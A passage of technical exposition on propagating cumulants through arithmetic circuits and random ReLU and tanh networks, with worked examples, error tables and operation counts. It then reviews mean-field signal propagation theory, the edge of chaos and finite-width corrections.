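The product rule for a cumulant of order r contains a cumulant of order r + 1, so an estimator that stops at order K needs an approximation for the cumulant of order K + 1. Physicists who study quantum optics face a similar chain of equations. *QuantumCumulants.jl* (2021), a paper on software for simulating open quantum systems, describes the usual approach, which is to assume that the next cumulant is zero without computing it.

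Repeated squaring shows how much this can cost. Squaring a standard normal input z three times gives z⁸, which has mean 105. After the first squaring, the cumulants of z² are 1, 2, 8 and 48 for orders 1 to 4. The mean of z⁸ is the fourth moment of z², which the partition formula gives as

κ₁⁴ + 6κ₁²κ₂ + 3κ₂² + 4κ₁κ₃ + κ₄ = 1 + 12 + 12 + 32 + 48 = 105.

Suppose the estimator computes all four cumulants of z² from z, keeps those up to order K, and estimates the mean of z⁸ from them. With K = 2, it includes only the first three terms and gives 25. K = 3 adds 32, for an estimate of 57, and K = 4 adds another 48, for 105. The covariance rules also give 25, by computing mean 1 and variance 2 for z², then mean 3 and variance 16 for z⁴, and then mean 9 + 16 = 25 for z⁸. Mean propagation gives 0.

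This is a demanding test because rare large values of z supply much of the mean. It is hard for sampling too, which needs about 18,000 runs to reduce its typical error to 10%. But the truncated estimates get worse quickly as the circuit gets deeper. After a fourth squaring, the true mean is 2,027,025, while K = 2 gives 1,713 and even K = 4 gives only 368,145.

Algorithm 1 needs a higher K to reach the same estimates, because it expands one copy of a node at a time. To find the variance of u = z × z, it expands the first u in κ(u, u) and gets κ(z, z, u) + 2κ(z)κ(z, u). The first term has order 3, so the algorithm treats it as zero if the list contains only single nodes and pairs. The second term is zero because z has mean zero. The algorithm therefore gives z² a variance of 0 instead of 2. Expanding both copies together avoids this error because it leaves only cumulants of z, including two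 terms that each equal Var(z)Var(z) = 1.

The table gives both sets of estimates for z⁸, assuming that the estimator tracks every cumulant up to order K.

| K | All copies expanded together | One copy at a time (Algorithm 1, corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 1 |
| 3 | 57 | 25 |
| 4 | 105 | 57 |
| 5 | 105 | 105 |

On this circuit, Algorithm 1 is always one order behind. So giving it every pair of nodes does not reproduce Christiano and colleagues' covariance rules, although they present it as a generalisation of covariance propagation. The means and the covariances with earlier nodes follow the same formulas, but its formula for the variance of a product omits the terms Var(a)Var(b) + Cov(a, b)². This reduces the variance it computes for (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) from 5 to 2.

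### What higher orders cost

A circuit with m nodes has about mᴷ/K! different cumulants of order K. With 100 nodes, there are 100 means, 5,050 variances and covariances, 171,700 cumulants of order 3 and 4,421,275 of order 4. The product rule also has more terms at higher orders, since there are 2ʳ⁻¹ ways to split the other r − 1 members of a group of r. For a fixed K, these extra terms only multiply the time by a constant, so covariance propagation takes time proportional to m², and tracking everything up to order K takes time proportional to mᴷ.

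An argument can reduce the work by listing only the cumulants that seem to matter. Christiano and colleagues say that the algorithm can run in time roughly proportional to the square of the list's length if it skips terms that are zero. In a neural network, the estimator can also save work by discarding one layer's cumulants once it has computed the next layer's. Wu and colleagues put the time for their basic network algorithm at nᴷ⁺¹ per layer of width n, up to a constant factor.

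### When truncation is exact

Mean propagation is exact if the two factors of every product are uncorrelated, as they are in any circuit without reconvergent fan-out. Covariance propagation gives the exact mean if every product gate multiplies two linear functions of the inputs, as in (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂).

For other circuits, a high enough K always gives an exact answer. Suppose the circuit multiplies out to a polynomial of degree D, before any terms cancel. Each use of the product rule replaces a node with factors whose degrees add up to that node's degree. Starting from the output, the algorithm therefore never needs the cumulant of more than D nodes, unless one of them is a constant, in which case the cumulant is exactly zero. So tracking every cumulant up to order D is enough. For z⁸ this guarantees an exact answer at K = 8, though K = 5 is enough because the higher cumulants of z are zero.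 But each squaring doubles the degree, so ten squarings in a row give a degree of 1,024, and the guarantee is useless for deep circuits.

Below that point, a larger K does not necessarily give a better estimate. Let x = z² − 1, which has cumulants 0, 2, 8 and 48, and consider the mean of 6x³ − x⁴. The true value is 6 × 8 − 60 = −12. An estimator that keeps only the mean and variance of x gives 0 − 12 = −12, which is correct because the contributions of the two cumulants it ignores cancel. Adding the third cumulant changes the estimate to 48 − 12 = 36, and adding the fourth brings it back to −12.

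Higher-order truncations can also increase the error in problems that weren't designed as counterexamples. In *Determining the validity of cumulant expansions for central spin models*, Fowler-Wright, Arnardóttir and colleagues (2023) studied a quantum system in which many particles interact with a single central one. They found that a higher-order truncation can have a larger error than mean-field theory, which ignores all correlations, even when the truncation converges to the right answer as the number of particles grows. Physicists had widely expected higher orders to be more accurate. Even and odd orders can also converge differently. In neural networks, Wu and colleagues report that raising K can increase the error when the network is narrow.

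Christiano and colleagues call mean propagation "better than nothing", meaning that they expect it to usually beat guessing 0, though they don't try to make this precise. They found covariance propagation much more reasonable on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and say that higher cumulants continued to help, but they published no figures for either. They acknowledge that it is easy to build circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than guessing 0, such as the difference of the two versions of z⁴. One could prove accuracy for circuits drawn from some random distribution, but they point out that the result might not apply to any realistic circuit. They were also dissatisfied with the estimates, which can be negative for the mean of a square.

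## Carrying cumulants through the layers of a neural network

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues carries the cumulants of all n neurons, up to order K, through a multilayer perceptron one layer at a time. In each layer, the linear step is exact and the nonlinear step needs approximations.

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be a layer's inputs, Z₁, …, Zₙ its preactivations (the results of multiplying the inputs by the weight matrix), and φ its activation function, the nonlinear function applied to each preactivation. The default φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The weights are independent normal variables with variance 2/n, which keeps the signals at about the same scale from layer to layer.

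### The linear step

Each preactivation is a weighted sum, Zₐ = Σᵢ WₐᵢXᵢ. Because cumulants are linear in each argument, the weights come straight out. At order 3, for example,

κ(Zₐ, Z_b, Z_c) = Σ WₐᵢW_bⱼW_cₖ κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ),

where the sum runs over all i, j and k. At order k there are k copies of the weight matrix, one for each argument. At order 1 this is ordinary matrix multiplication of the means, and at order 2 the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. If a layer has bias terms (constants added to the preactivations), the algorithm adds them to the means and changes nothing else.

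Evaluating the order-3 formula entry by entry would take about n⁶ multiplications. Multiplying by one copy of W at a time takes about 3n⁴, which is some 22,000 times fewer at width 256. At high orders, this step still takes the most computation of any part of the basic algorithm.

The network's inputs are independent standard normal variables, so their covariance matrix is the identity and their other cumulants are zero. The first layer's preactivations are therefore exactly Gaussian, with covariance matrix WWᵀ. Preactivations from the second layer on are only approximately Gaussian.

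### Hermite expansions

To handle φ as the previous section handled products, we need to write it as a sum of polynomials. A Taylor series is a poor choice. ReLU has a kink at 0, so it has no Taylor series there. Even for a smooth φ, the series produces infinitely many terms that involve only the preactivation's mean and variance, which do not shrink as the network gets wider. Truncating the series drops some of these terms, so an error remains however wide the network is.

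Wu and colleagues use Hermite polynomials instead. The first few are He₀(u) = 1, He₁(u) = u, He₂(u) = u² − 1 and He₃(u) = u³ − 3u. If u is a standard normal variable, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages 0. Let Y be a Gaussian with the same mean μ and variance σ² as the preactivation. The Hermite expansion of φ is

φ(z) = h₀ + h₁σHe₁(u) + h₂σ²He₂(u)/2! + h₃σ³He₃(u)/3! + …, where u = (z − μ)/σ.

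The Hermite coefficient hₖ is the average of φ(Y)Heₖ((Y − μ)/σ), divided by σᵏ. So h₀ is the mean of φ(Y), and h₁ is the average slope of φ. Each neuron gets its own expansion, because each has its own mean and variance.

For ReLU, the first three coefficients are h₀ = μΦ(μ/σ) + σg(μ/σ), h₁ = Φ(μ/σ) and h₂ = g(μ/σ)/σ, where g is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a standard normal input, h₀ to h₄ are 0.399, 0.5, 0.399, 0 and −0.399. The first three terms of the expansion give 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1), which accounts for 97% of the variance of ReLU(z).

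Tanh has no such formulas, so Wu and colleagues compute its coefficients by numerical integration at 100 points. They concede that this is arguably not "sample-free", although it involves only one variable at a time.

### The diagram summation formula

The next task is to find a joint cumulant of several outputs, such as κ(φ(Z₁), φ(Z₂), φ(Z₃)). Replacing each φ with its expansion turns this into a sum of cumulants of polynomials, and the diagram summation formula organises the result:

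1. For each output, draw a cluster of dots. A cluster of k dots stands for the order-k Hermite term, and each dot stands for one copy of that output's preactivation.
2. Divide all the dots into blocks, ignoring the boundaries between clusters. This gives one diagram.
3. Discard the diagram unless it is connected, meaning that one can get from any dot to any other by moving within clusters and within blocks.
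4. Discard it, too, if any block is a single dot or a pair of dots from the same cluster.
5. Otherwise, multiply together hₖ/k! for each cluster of k dots and, for each block, the joint cumulant of its preactivations.
6. Add up the results over all cluster sizes and all remaining diagrams.

Rule 3 is the linking condition in Leonov and Shiryaev's formula for cumulants of products. Rule 4 comes from using Hermite polynomials. The Hermite coefficients already include the mean that a single dot would contribute and the variance that a pair from one cluster would contribute. Similar diagrams appear in the cluster expansions of statistical physics.

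For two outputs with jointly Gaussian preactivations, only blocks of two dots can contribute, and each must join one cluster to the other. Both clusters then need the same number of dots, k. There are k! ways to pair them, which cancels one of the two factors of 1/k!. Writing C for Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) and hₖ(i) for neuron i's coefficient, we get

Cov(φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)) = h₁(i)h₁(j)C + h₂(i)h₂(j)C²/2! + h₃(i)h₃(j)C³/3! + …

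Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024) derived this covariance formula by another route in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*. They write hₖ as the k-th derivative of the output's mean with respect to μ, which gives the same value.

The formula also corrects the mean of φ(Z) when the preactivation Z is not Gaussian. With a single cluster, the smallest allowed block has three dots, so the mean is h₀ + h₃κ₃/3! + h₄κ₄/4! + …, where κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of Z. Suppose Z has a Laplace distribution (symmetric, with an exponential tail on each side) with mean 0 and variance 1, so that κ₃ = 0 and κ₄ = 3. The true mean of ReLU(Z) is 0.354. The Gaussian estimate h₀ is 0.399, and the fourth-cumulant term lowers this to 0.349.

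But adding the sixth-order term brings the estimate back to 0.399, and adding the eighth-order terms takes it to 0.26. Wu and colleagues do not expect the infinite sum to converge for a network of fixed width, but they do expect the sum with a fixed cut-off to become accurate as the width grows, because the higher cumulants of the preactivations shrink. Their proofs cover polynomial activation functions, for which the sum is finite, but not ReLU.

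### Why repeated neurons need separate treatment

Setting i = j in the covariance formula gives a variance. For ReLU on a standard normal input, the exact variance is E[ReLU(z)²] − E[ReLU(z)]² = 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341. The first term of the series gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, which is 27% too low. The second adds 0.080, the third is 0 and the fourth adds 0.007, so the series converges slowly. A wider network doesn't help, because C is now the variance of Z, which doesn't shrink as width grows.

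For two different neurons with correlation 0.1, the first term is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, and the exact covariance is 0.0258. The second term adds little because it contains C² = 0.01. In the first layer of a random network, two neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 at width 100. The first term is even more accurate at greater widths.

The covariances are smaller than the variances because the terms in them mostly cancel. In the first layer, the variance of Zₐ is ΣⱼWₐⱼ², a sum of n positive terms averaging 2/n, so it is close to 2. The covariance of Zₐ and Z_b is ΣⱼWₐⱼW_bⱼ. Its n terms are about as large, but their signs are random, so the sum is about 2/√n in size.

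The same thing happens at higher orders. For polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that a cumulant of order r is typically at most about n^(−(r−1)/2) in size. If every neuron in the cumulant appears an even number of times, this bound is √n times larger.

| Cumulant of the preactivations | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Mean, variance | 1 |
| Covariance of two different neurons | 1/√n |
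| Any third-order cumulant | 1/n |
| κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zⱼ) or κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zᵢ) | 1/n |
| Any other fourth-order cumulant | 1/(n√n) |

For a given K, the algorithm keeps only the diagrams whose typical size is larger than n^(−K/2). At K = 2, this leaves only the first term of the covariance series. At K = 3, it leaves five terms: the first two of the series, two with third-order cumulants, and one with κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zⱼ).

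### Power cumulants and the extra trace

The slow convergence for repeated neurons requires the first of two repairs. A power cumulant is a joint cumulant of powers of different neurons' outputs, such as κ(Xᵢ², Xⱼ). The algorithm expands φ² and higher powers of φ in Hermite polynomials as well as φ itself, and uses the diagrams only for power cumulants, where no neuron appears in two clusters. It then recovers the ordinary cumulants from identities such as

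- κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ) = E[Xᵢ²] − E[Xᵢ]²
- κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = κ(Xᵢ², Xⱼ) − 2E[Xᵢ]κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

For ReLU on a standard normal input, E[X²] is the coefficient h₀ of the squared ReLU, which is 0.5. The first identity then gives a variance of 0.341 without summing a series.

Power cumulants serve the same purpose as expanding both copies of a node together in arithmetic circuits. The average slope of z² is 0, so without power cumulants the first term of the covariance series would give z² a variance of 0, as Christiano and colleagues' Algorithm 1 does.

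The second repair applies only when K is odd. In the table of sizes, κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zⱼ) is as large as a third-order cumulant, so an algorithm that tracked orders 1 to 3 and dropped all of order 4 would lose terms as important as those it kept. The same problem arises at K = 1, because variances are as large as means. Wu and colleagues therefore keep one extra number, the full trace of the cumulants of order K + 1. At K = 1 this is ΣᵢVar(Xᵢ), and at K = 3 it is the sum of κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xⱼ) over all i and j.

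A single number is enough because the next layer's random weights average over the neurons. At K = 1, the variance of Zₐ is the sum of WₐⱼWₐₖCov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) over all j and k. The terms with j = k add up to about twice the average variance, whichever neurons the variance comes from. The other terms, about n² of them, have random signs and sizes of about 1/(n√n), so together they change the result by only about 1/√n.

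Without the two repairs, the error stops falling as the width increases. ARC describes details like these as essential to the method's low error, and says its researchers discovered them only after they set out to beat random sampling. Both the sizes and the averaging depend on the weights being random. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can be much larger than the sizes in the table.

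### The algorithms for K = 1 and K = 2

At K = 1, the algorithm stores n means μᵢ and the average variance v. It starts with every μᵢ = 0 and v = 1, and repeats these steps for each weight matrix W:

1. Replace the list of means μ with Wμ.
2. Set each neuron's variance σᵢ² to v times the sum of the squared weights in row i of W.
3. If W is the last matrix, return μ and stop.
4. For each neuron, let Y be a normal variable with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and compute aᵢ = E[φ(Y)] and bᵢ = E[φ(Y)²].
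5. Set μᵢ to aᵢ, and set v to the average of bᵢ − aᵢ² over all neurons.

Wu and colleagues call this mean propagation, but unlike the method of the same name for arithmetic circuits, it tracks an average variance. Tracking each neuron's variance separately would be more accurate, but they use the average because it fits their general scheme.

At K = 2, the algorithm stores the means and the full covariance matrix Σ, which starts as the identity. For each weight matrix:

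1. Replace μ with Wμ.
2. Replace Σ with WΣWᵀ.
3. If W is the last matrix, return μ and stop.
4. Compute aᵢ and bᵢ as before, taking the variance σᵢ² from the diagonal of Σ. Also compute cᵢ, the Hermite coefficient h₁.
5. Set μᵢ to aᵢ and the variance Σᵢᵢ to bᵢ − aᵢ².
6. For each pair of different neurons, multiply Σᵢⱼ by cᵢcⱼ.

For ReLU, the earlier formulas for h₀ and h₁ give aᵢ and cᵢ, and bᵢ = (μᵢ² + σᵢ²)Φ(μᵢ/σᵢ) + μᵢσᵢg(μᵢ/σᵢ). Step 5 uses a power cumulant, and step 6 uses the first term of the covariance series.

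A tiny network shows how much error each approximation introduces. Let Z₁ = x₁ and Z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, so both have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.6. The next layer has one neuron, which computes ReLU(D) for D = ReLU(Z₁) − ReLU(Z₂). By symmetry D has mean 0, so if it were Gaussian with variance s², the output's mean would be 0.399s.

| Method | Variance of D | Mean output |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.682 | 0.329 |
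| K = 2 | 0.382 | 0.246 |
| K = 2 with exact covariances | 0.322 | 0.227 |
| True value | 0.322 | 0.178 |

The K = 1 estimate omits the covariance between the two ReLUs. The K = 2 estimate includes it but approximates it as 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, when the true value is 0.180. Even with the exact covariance, the estimate is 27% too high, because D is far from Gaussian. D equals 0 whenever Z₁ and Z₂ are both negative, which happens 35% of the time. In a wide random network, correlations are much smaller than 0.6 and each preactivation sums many terms instead of two, so all these errors shrink.

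### Augmented and factorized versions

Wu and colleagues also give two variants of the basic algorithm. One, the augmented version, keeps more information about the cumulants of order above K. Setting two indices of a cumulant equal and summing over them leaves an array with two fewer indices. At K = 3, the basic algorithm does this twice to the fourth-order cumulants, leaving a single number. The augmented algorithm also keeps the result of doing it once, an n × n matrix with entries Σᵢκ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ). This lowers the error but doesn't change how fast the error falls with width.

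The factorized version gives exactly the same estimates as the algorithm it modifies, but stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly, because most of them start out as products of smaller arrays. If a layer's preactivations are Gaussian, for example, three different outputs can still have a nonzero third-order cumulant because ReLU is nonlinear. The largest diagrams for this cumulant are chains that join neuron i to j and j to k, and each contributes h₁(i)h₂(j)h₁(k)CᵢⱼCⱼₖ. All n³ of these values can be computed from one n × n covariance matrix and a few lists of coefficients.

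The algorithm therefore writes the third-order cumulants as a sum of products of entries from three matrices A, B and C, each with n rows and J columns. To carry them through a weight matrix W, it computes WA, WB and WC, each of which takes about n²J operations. Every layer adds 6n columns, so J is 6n after the first layer and 6nL after the last. The total number of operations grows as n³L² instead of n⁴L.

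The table gives the two leading terms of Wu and colleagues' count of arithmetic operations for a ReLU network of width n with L hidden layers.

| K | Basic | Augmented | Factorized | Factorized augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4n²L + 66nL | same as basic | same as basic | same as basic |
| 2 | 7n³L + 26n²L | 11n³L + 150n²L | same as basic | same as augmented |
| 3 | (7/3)n⁴L + 252n³L | (7/3)n⁴L + 260n³L | 30n³L² + 39n³L | 72n³L² + 264n³L |
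| 4 | (5/4)n⁵L + 224n⁴L | (5/4)n⁵L + 3083n⁴L | 24n⁴L² + (79/3)n⁴L | 60n⁴L² + 1069n⁴L |

At width 256 with four hidden layers and K = 3, these terms come to 57 billion operations for the basic version and 11 billion for the factorized one. Factorizing loses its advantage in deep networks, and at this width the two versions take the same number of operations at about 27 hidden layers. At K = 4 the augmented and basic versions have the same leading term, but at width 256 the augmented one takes about six times as many operations because their second terms differ.

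The counts assume software that computes each repeated entry of a symmetric array only once. The published code doesn't do this, so Wu and colleagues adjusted its counts to leave out the duplicated work.

### Earlier methods for propagating uncertainty

Most of the methods for K = 1 and K = 2 come from research on how uncertainty in a network's input affects its output. In *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, Frey and Hinton (1999) studied networks that pass Gaussian variables through nonlinear functions, and gave formulas for the mean and variance of ReLU and several other functions of a Gaussian variable.

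Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, built on this to carry a mean and a variance for every neuron through a deep network. They used it to train networks that output an uncertainty with each prediction. They did not track covariances, so their method falls between K = 1, which keeps only the average variance, and K = 2.

Ignoring covariances can cause large errors when neurons share a signal. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, give the example of a layer that makes m copies of a standard normal input and then averages them. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1, but a method that treats the copies as independent gives a variance of 1/m.

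Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) came closest to the full algorithm in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*. They showed how to carry cumulants of any order through a network, using Feynman diagrams from physics and, for ReLU, an expansion equivalent to the Hermite expansion. In practice, they used higher-order cumulants only at the first layer and tracked only means and covariances after that. A first-layer neuron sums over the inputs, which may be few, so its higher cumulants need not be small even in a wide network.

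They also tested the Gaussian approximation on trained networks, which Wu and colleagues' guarantees do not cover. They compared predicted and actual output distributions across 50 networks on a task with two inputs and two classes. The trained networks averaged 97.0% accuracy out of a possible 97.5%. The discrepancy between the distributions was generally small, but it grew with depth and was larger after training than before. This is encouraging evidence for K = 2 beyond random weights, but only for a very simple task.

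Wright and colleagues track the full covariance matrix, using a series that gives covariances to any desired precision if the preactivations are Gaussian. Kuang and Lin track the same quantities but replace the series with closed formulas for ReLU and four other functions. They also cover residual layers, which add a linear function of a layer's input to its output. On random networks with large input variance, their method's median error in Kullback–Leibler divergence was tens to thousands of times smaller than that of common alternatives. Wu and colleagues calculate that exact covariances would make little difference in wide random networks, where the first term of the series is already accurate enough.

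No formula for covariances can correct the assumption that the preactivations are Gaussian, and Kuang and Lin give an example in which this assumption fails. A first neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability. A second outputs a constant α if the first exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so it always outputs 0. The first neuron has mean 1 and variance 1, and a Gaussian with that mean and variance exceeds 3 with probability 0.023. The estimated mean output is therefore 0.023α instead of 0, and this error grows without limit as α increases. Higher cumulants can reduce such errors. The first neuron's third cumulant is 0 and its fourth is −2, and adding the fourth-order term of the diagram formula lowers the estimate to 0.014α.

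## Averages over random weights: signal propagation in deep networks

Unlike Wu and colleagues, most theorists of wide networks study annealed averages, fixing one or two inputs and averaging over random weights. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) used this approach in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* to work out how signals travel through a deep network. In their mean-field theory, each neuron responds to an average over the whole previous layer.

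### Recursions for variance and correlation

Let the weights be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/n, and let the biases have variance σ_b². Fix an input, and suppose that it produces preactivations z₁, …, zₙ in some layer. A preactivation in the next layer is a weighted sum of the values φ(zⱼ), plus a bias. Given the zⱼ, this is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is exactly normal, with mean 0 and variance

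σ_w² × (average of φ(zⱼ)² over the n neurons) + σ_b².

In a wide layer, the average over neurons is close to its expected value. Replacing one with the other is the theory's only approximation, and it gives a recursion for the variance q of the preactivations:

q_next = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b², where z is a standard normal variable.

For ReLU the expected square is q/2, so without biases each layer multiplies q by σ_w²/2. The signal then grows or shrinks exponentially with depth unless σ_w² = 2. Wu and colleagues use this weight variance.

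Two inputs passing through the same network need one more number, the correlation c between a neuron's preactivations on the first input and on the second. Once q has settled at a fixed value q*, the same argument gives

c_next = (σ_w² E[φ(U)φ(V)] + σ_b²) / q*,

where U and V are jointly normal with mean 0, variance q* and correlation c. The previous section's covariance series came from the same expectation, E[φ(U)φ(V)]. There U and V stood for two neurons on a random input, and here they stand for two inputs to a random neuron.

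Poole and colleagues simulated individual tanh networks 1,000 neurons wide, and the results matched the recursions well. The variance often settled within four layers, while correlations typically took about 20.

### Order, chaos and the critical line

Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point of the correlation recursion. To see what happens to inputs that are nearly identical, let a neuron's two preactivations differ by a small amount δ. Its outputs then differ by about φ′(z)δ, so each layer multiplies the squared distance between the two signals by

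χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²].

If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where inputs grow more alike from layer to layer and their correlation tends to 1. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs separate and correlations settle at a value below 1 that doesn't depend on their initial value. The critical line χ₁ = 1, also called the edge of chaos, divides the two phases. For tanh, the line starts at σ_w² = 1 when the bias variance is zero and moves to larger weight variances as the bias variance grows.

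Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, calculated how quickly correlations settle. In the ordered phase, the gap between c and 1 shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every −1/ln χ₁ layers. This settling depth is about 9 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and 99 for χ₁ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite on the critical line. During training, gradients travel backwards through the network and each layer multiplies their variance by the same χ₁, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. On two image-classification tasks, networks trained successfully when their depth was not much greater than the settling depth. Current networks mostly avoid the problem with normalisation layers and skip connections, which these recursions leave out.

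For ReLU, the critical line shrinks to a single point, with weight variance 2 and no biases. The correlation recursion there has a closed form:

c_next = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π.

Two uncorrelated inputs reach a correlation of 1/π, or 0.32, after one layer. ReLU's output is never negative, so even independent outputs have a positive average product. That average is 0.399² = 0.159, and multiplying it by the weight variance of 2 gives 0.32. The correlation then rises to 0.49 after two layers, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten.

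In a critically initialised ReLU network, the correlation between two inputs rises slowly towards 1 with depth. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) showed in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* that when the number of layers ℓ is large, the gap between the correlation and 1 is about 9π²/(2ℓ²), which is less than half a percent at 100 layers. For smooth functions such as tanh, the gap on the critical line shrinks more slowly, as 1/ℓ, so these networks keep different inputs distinguishable to a greater depth.

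### Why this does not estimate one network's output

For any fixed input, the output averages 0 over random weights, because the final weights are as likely to be negative as positive. The theory's estimate of a particular network's mean output is therefore 0, whatever its weights. The ReLU correlations show how poor this estimate is.

In Wu and colleagues' ReLU networks, each output has a mean square of 2. For one network and two independent random inputs, x and x′, the product of the two outputs, averaged over x and x′, is the square of the network's mean output. When n is large, x and x′ are almost uncorrelated, so the recursion also gives the average of this product over networks. With four hidden layers, the correlation between the two outputs is 0.68, so the average product is 2 × 0.68 = 1.36.

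A typical network's mean output is therefore about 1.17 above or below 0. The remaining 0.64 of the mean square is variance over inputs. Guessing 0 for the mean output gives a mean squared error of 1.36, while using the network's output on one random input gives 0.64.

The theory gives the typical size of a neuron's mean output, but the actual value depends on the weights and varies from one network to the next, however wide the networks are. Variances and correlations are averages over all the neurons in a layer, and these averages are nearly the same in every wide network, so the simulations of individual networks matched the recursions.

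### Near-Gaussian layers and the depth-to-width ratio

Some of the theory does help with individual networks, especially its account of when preactivations are close to Gaussian. If the depth stays fixed while the width n goes to infinity, a random network's outputs on any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, proved how fast the higher cumulants shrink as n grows. Odd cumulants over random weights are exactly zero, and a cumulant of order 2k is at most about 1/nᵏ⁻¹ in size.

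The deviations come from the one approximation in the variance recursion. At finite width, the average over n neurons fluctuates, so a preactivation is a Gaussian whose variance is random. All the neurons in a layer share this variance, so they are dependent even though they are uncorrelated over the weights.

For ReLU with weight variance 2, each layer multiplies the variance by the average of n independent terms, each of which has mean 1 and variance 5. The variance keeps its expected value, but its mean square grows by a factor of 1 + 5/n per layer. If we scale the expected variance to 1, the fourth cumulant of a preactivation after ℓ layers is

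3[(1 + 5/n)^ℓ − 1] ≈ 15ℓ/n.

At width 100, this is 0.31 after two layers and 1.43 after eight. At width 256, it is 0.24 after four layers. For comparison, the Laplace distribution has a fourth cumulant of 3. Hanin's results give about 2ℓ/n for tanh on its critical line, so tanh networks stay close to Gaussian through more layers.

The ratio of depth to width controls the deviation in both cases. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a monograph by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, develops a theory around this ratio. Keeping only the corrections of order 1/n is accurate when the ratio is small but not zero, but corrections of every order matter when depth and width are comparable. The random variance of a ReLU network then has an approximately log-normal distribution, which is so skewed that in a network as deep as it is wide, the median variance is only about 8% of the mean.

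*Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (Nica and Ortmann, 2026) proves that the Gaussian approximation's error falls as 1/n at a fixed depth, and that including the fourth cumulant improves this to 1/n². The error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The paper also computes each layer's covariances and fourth cumulants from those of the previous layer, which amounts to cumulant propagation with weights as the random variables. This recursion underestimates the cumulants once 5ℓ/n is no longer small.

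The ratio matters less in networks that reuse their weights. Recurrent networks apply the same matrix at every time step, and *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) describes results in which infinite-width predictions break down after about √n steps, where n is the width. At width 10,000, they break down after on the order of a hundred steps, compared with thousands of layers in an ordinary network.

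Some of these results don't apply when the weights are fixed and the inputs are random. Different neurons have non-zero covariances and third-order cumulants over random inputs, whereas both are 0 when averaged over random weights. An estimator for a single network therefore has to compute them from that network's weights. The depth-to-width ratio probably still matters, since Wu and colleagues conjecture that it also controls their algorithm's error.

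### Typical networks and average networks

An average over networks can also differ from the value in a typical network. Suppose each layer independently multiplies the squared distance between two signals by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average squared distance stays constant, but in a typical network the squared distance falls by about 1% every two layers. The average doesn't fall because a few networks have unusually many factors of 1.1.

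Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculates how this shifts the critical line. For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, preserving the distance in a typical network requires a weight variance about 8/n above the infinite-width value. At width 64 the predicted shift is 0.12, and simulations give 0.14. Preserving the average distance requires a weight variance slightly below the infinite-width value. This explains why earlier calculations, which averaged over networks, showed no shift towards larger weights, although simulations of single networks did.

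The shift has a large effect on gradients in deep networks. In networks of width 64 initialised at the infinite-width critical point, the median squared gradient falls to 8% of its starting value over 96 layers. With the corrected weight variance, it falls only to 83%. The benefit for training is much smaller. In 96-layer networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the correction changed the average accuracy from 89.3% to 90.3%, which is within the margin of error.

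### When outputs on different inputs become nearly independent

ReLU makes different inputs look more alike with depth, but some other activation functions do the opposite. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) identify which ones in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They use no biases and choose the weight variance so that q stays at 1. For two inputs that are not multiples of each other, the correlation between the outputs then decays exponentially to 0 with depth if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and has mean 0 on a standard normal input.

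The proof uses the Hermite expansion of φ to write c_next as a power series in c. The coefficients are nonnegative and sum to 1. The constant term is the squared mean of φ(z) divided by its mean square, which for ReLU is the 1/π found earlier. If this term is 0, uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated, and the slope of the series at c = 0 is less than 1, so small correlations shrink by a constant factor per layer. If the constant term is positive, correlations settle at a positive value.

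Tanh meets the condition because it is an odd function. ReLU meets it after subtracting its mean, 0.399, from every output. With this shift, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 over three layers, and eventually each layer multiplies it by 0.73. The drawback is that networks that meet the condition are always chaotic. The curve of c_next against c is convex and passes through (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its slope at c = 1, which is χ₁, must be greater than 1.

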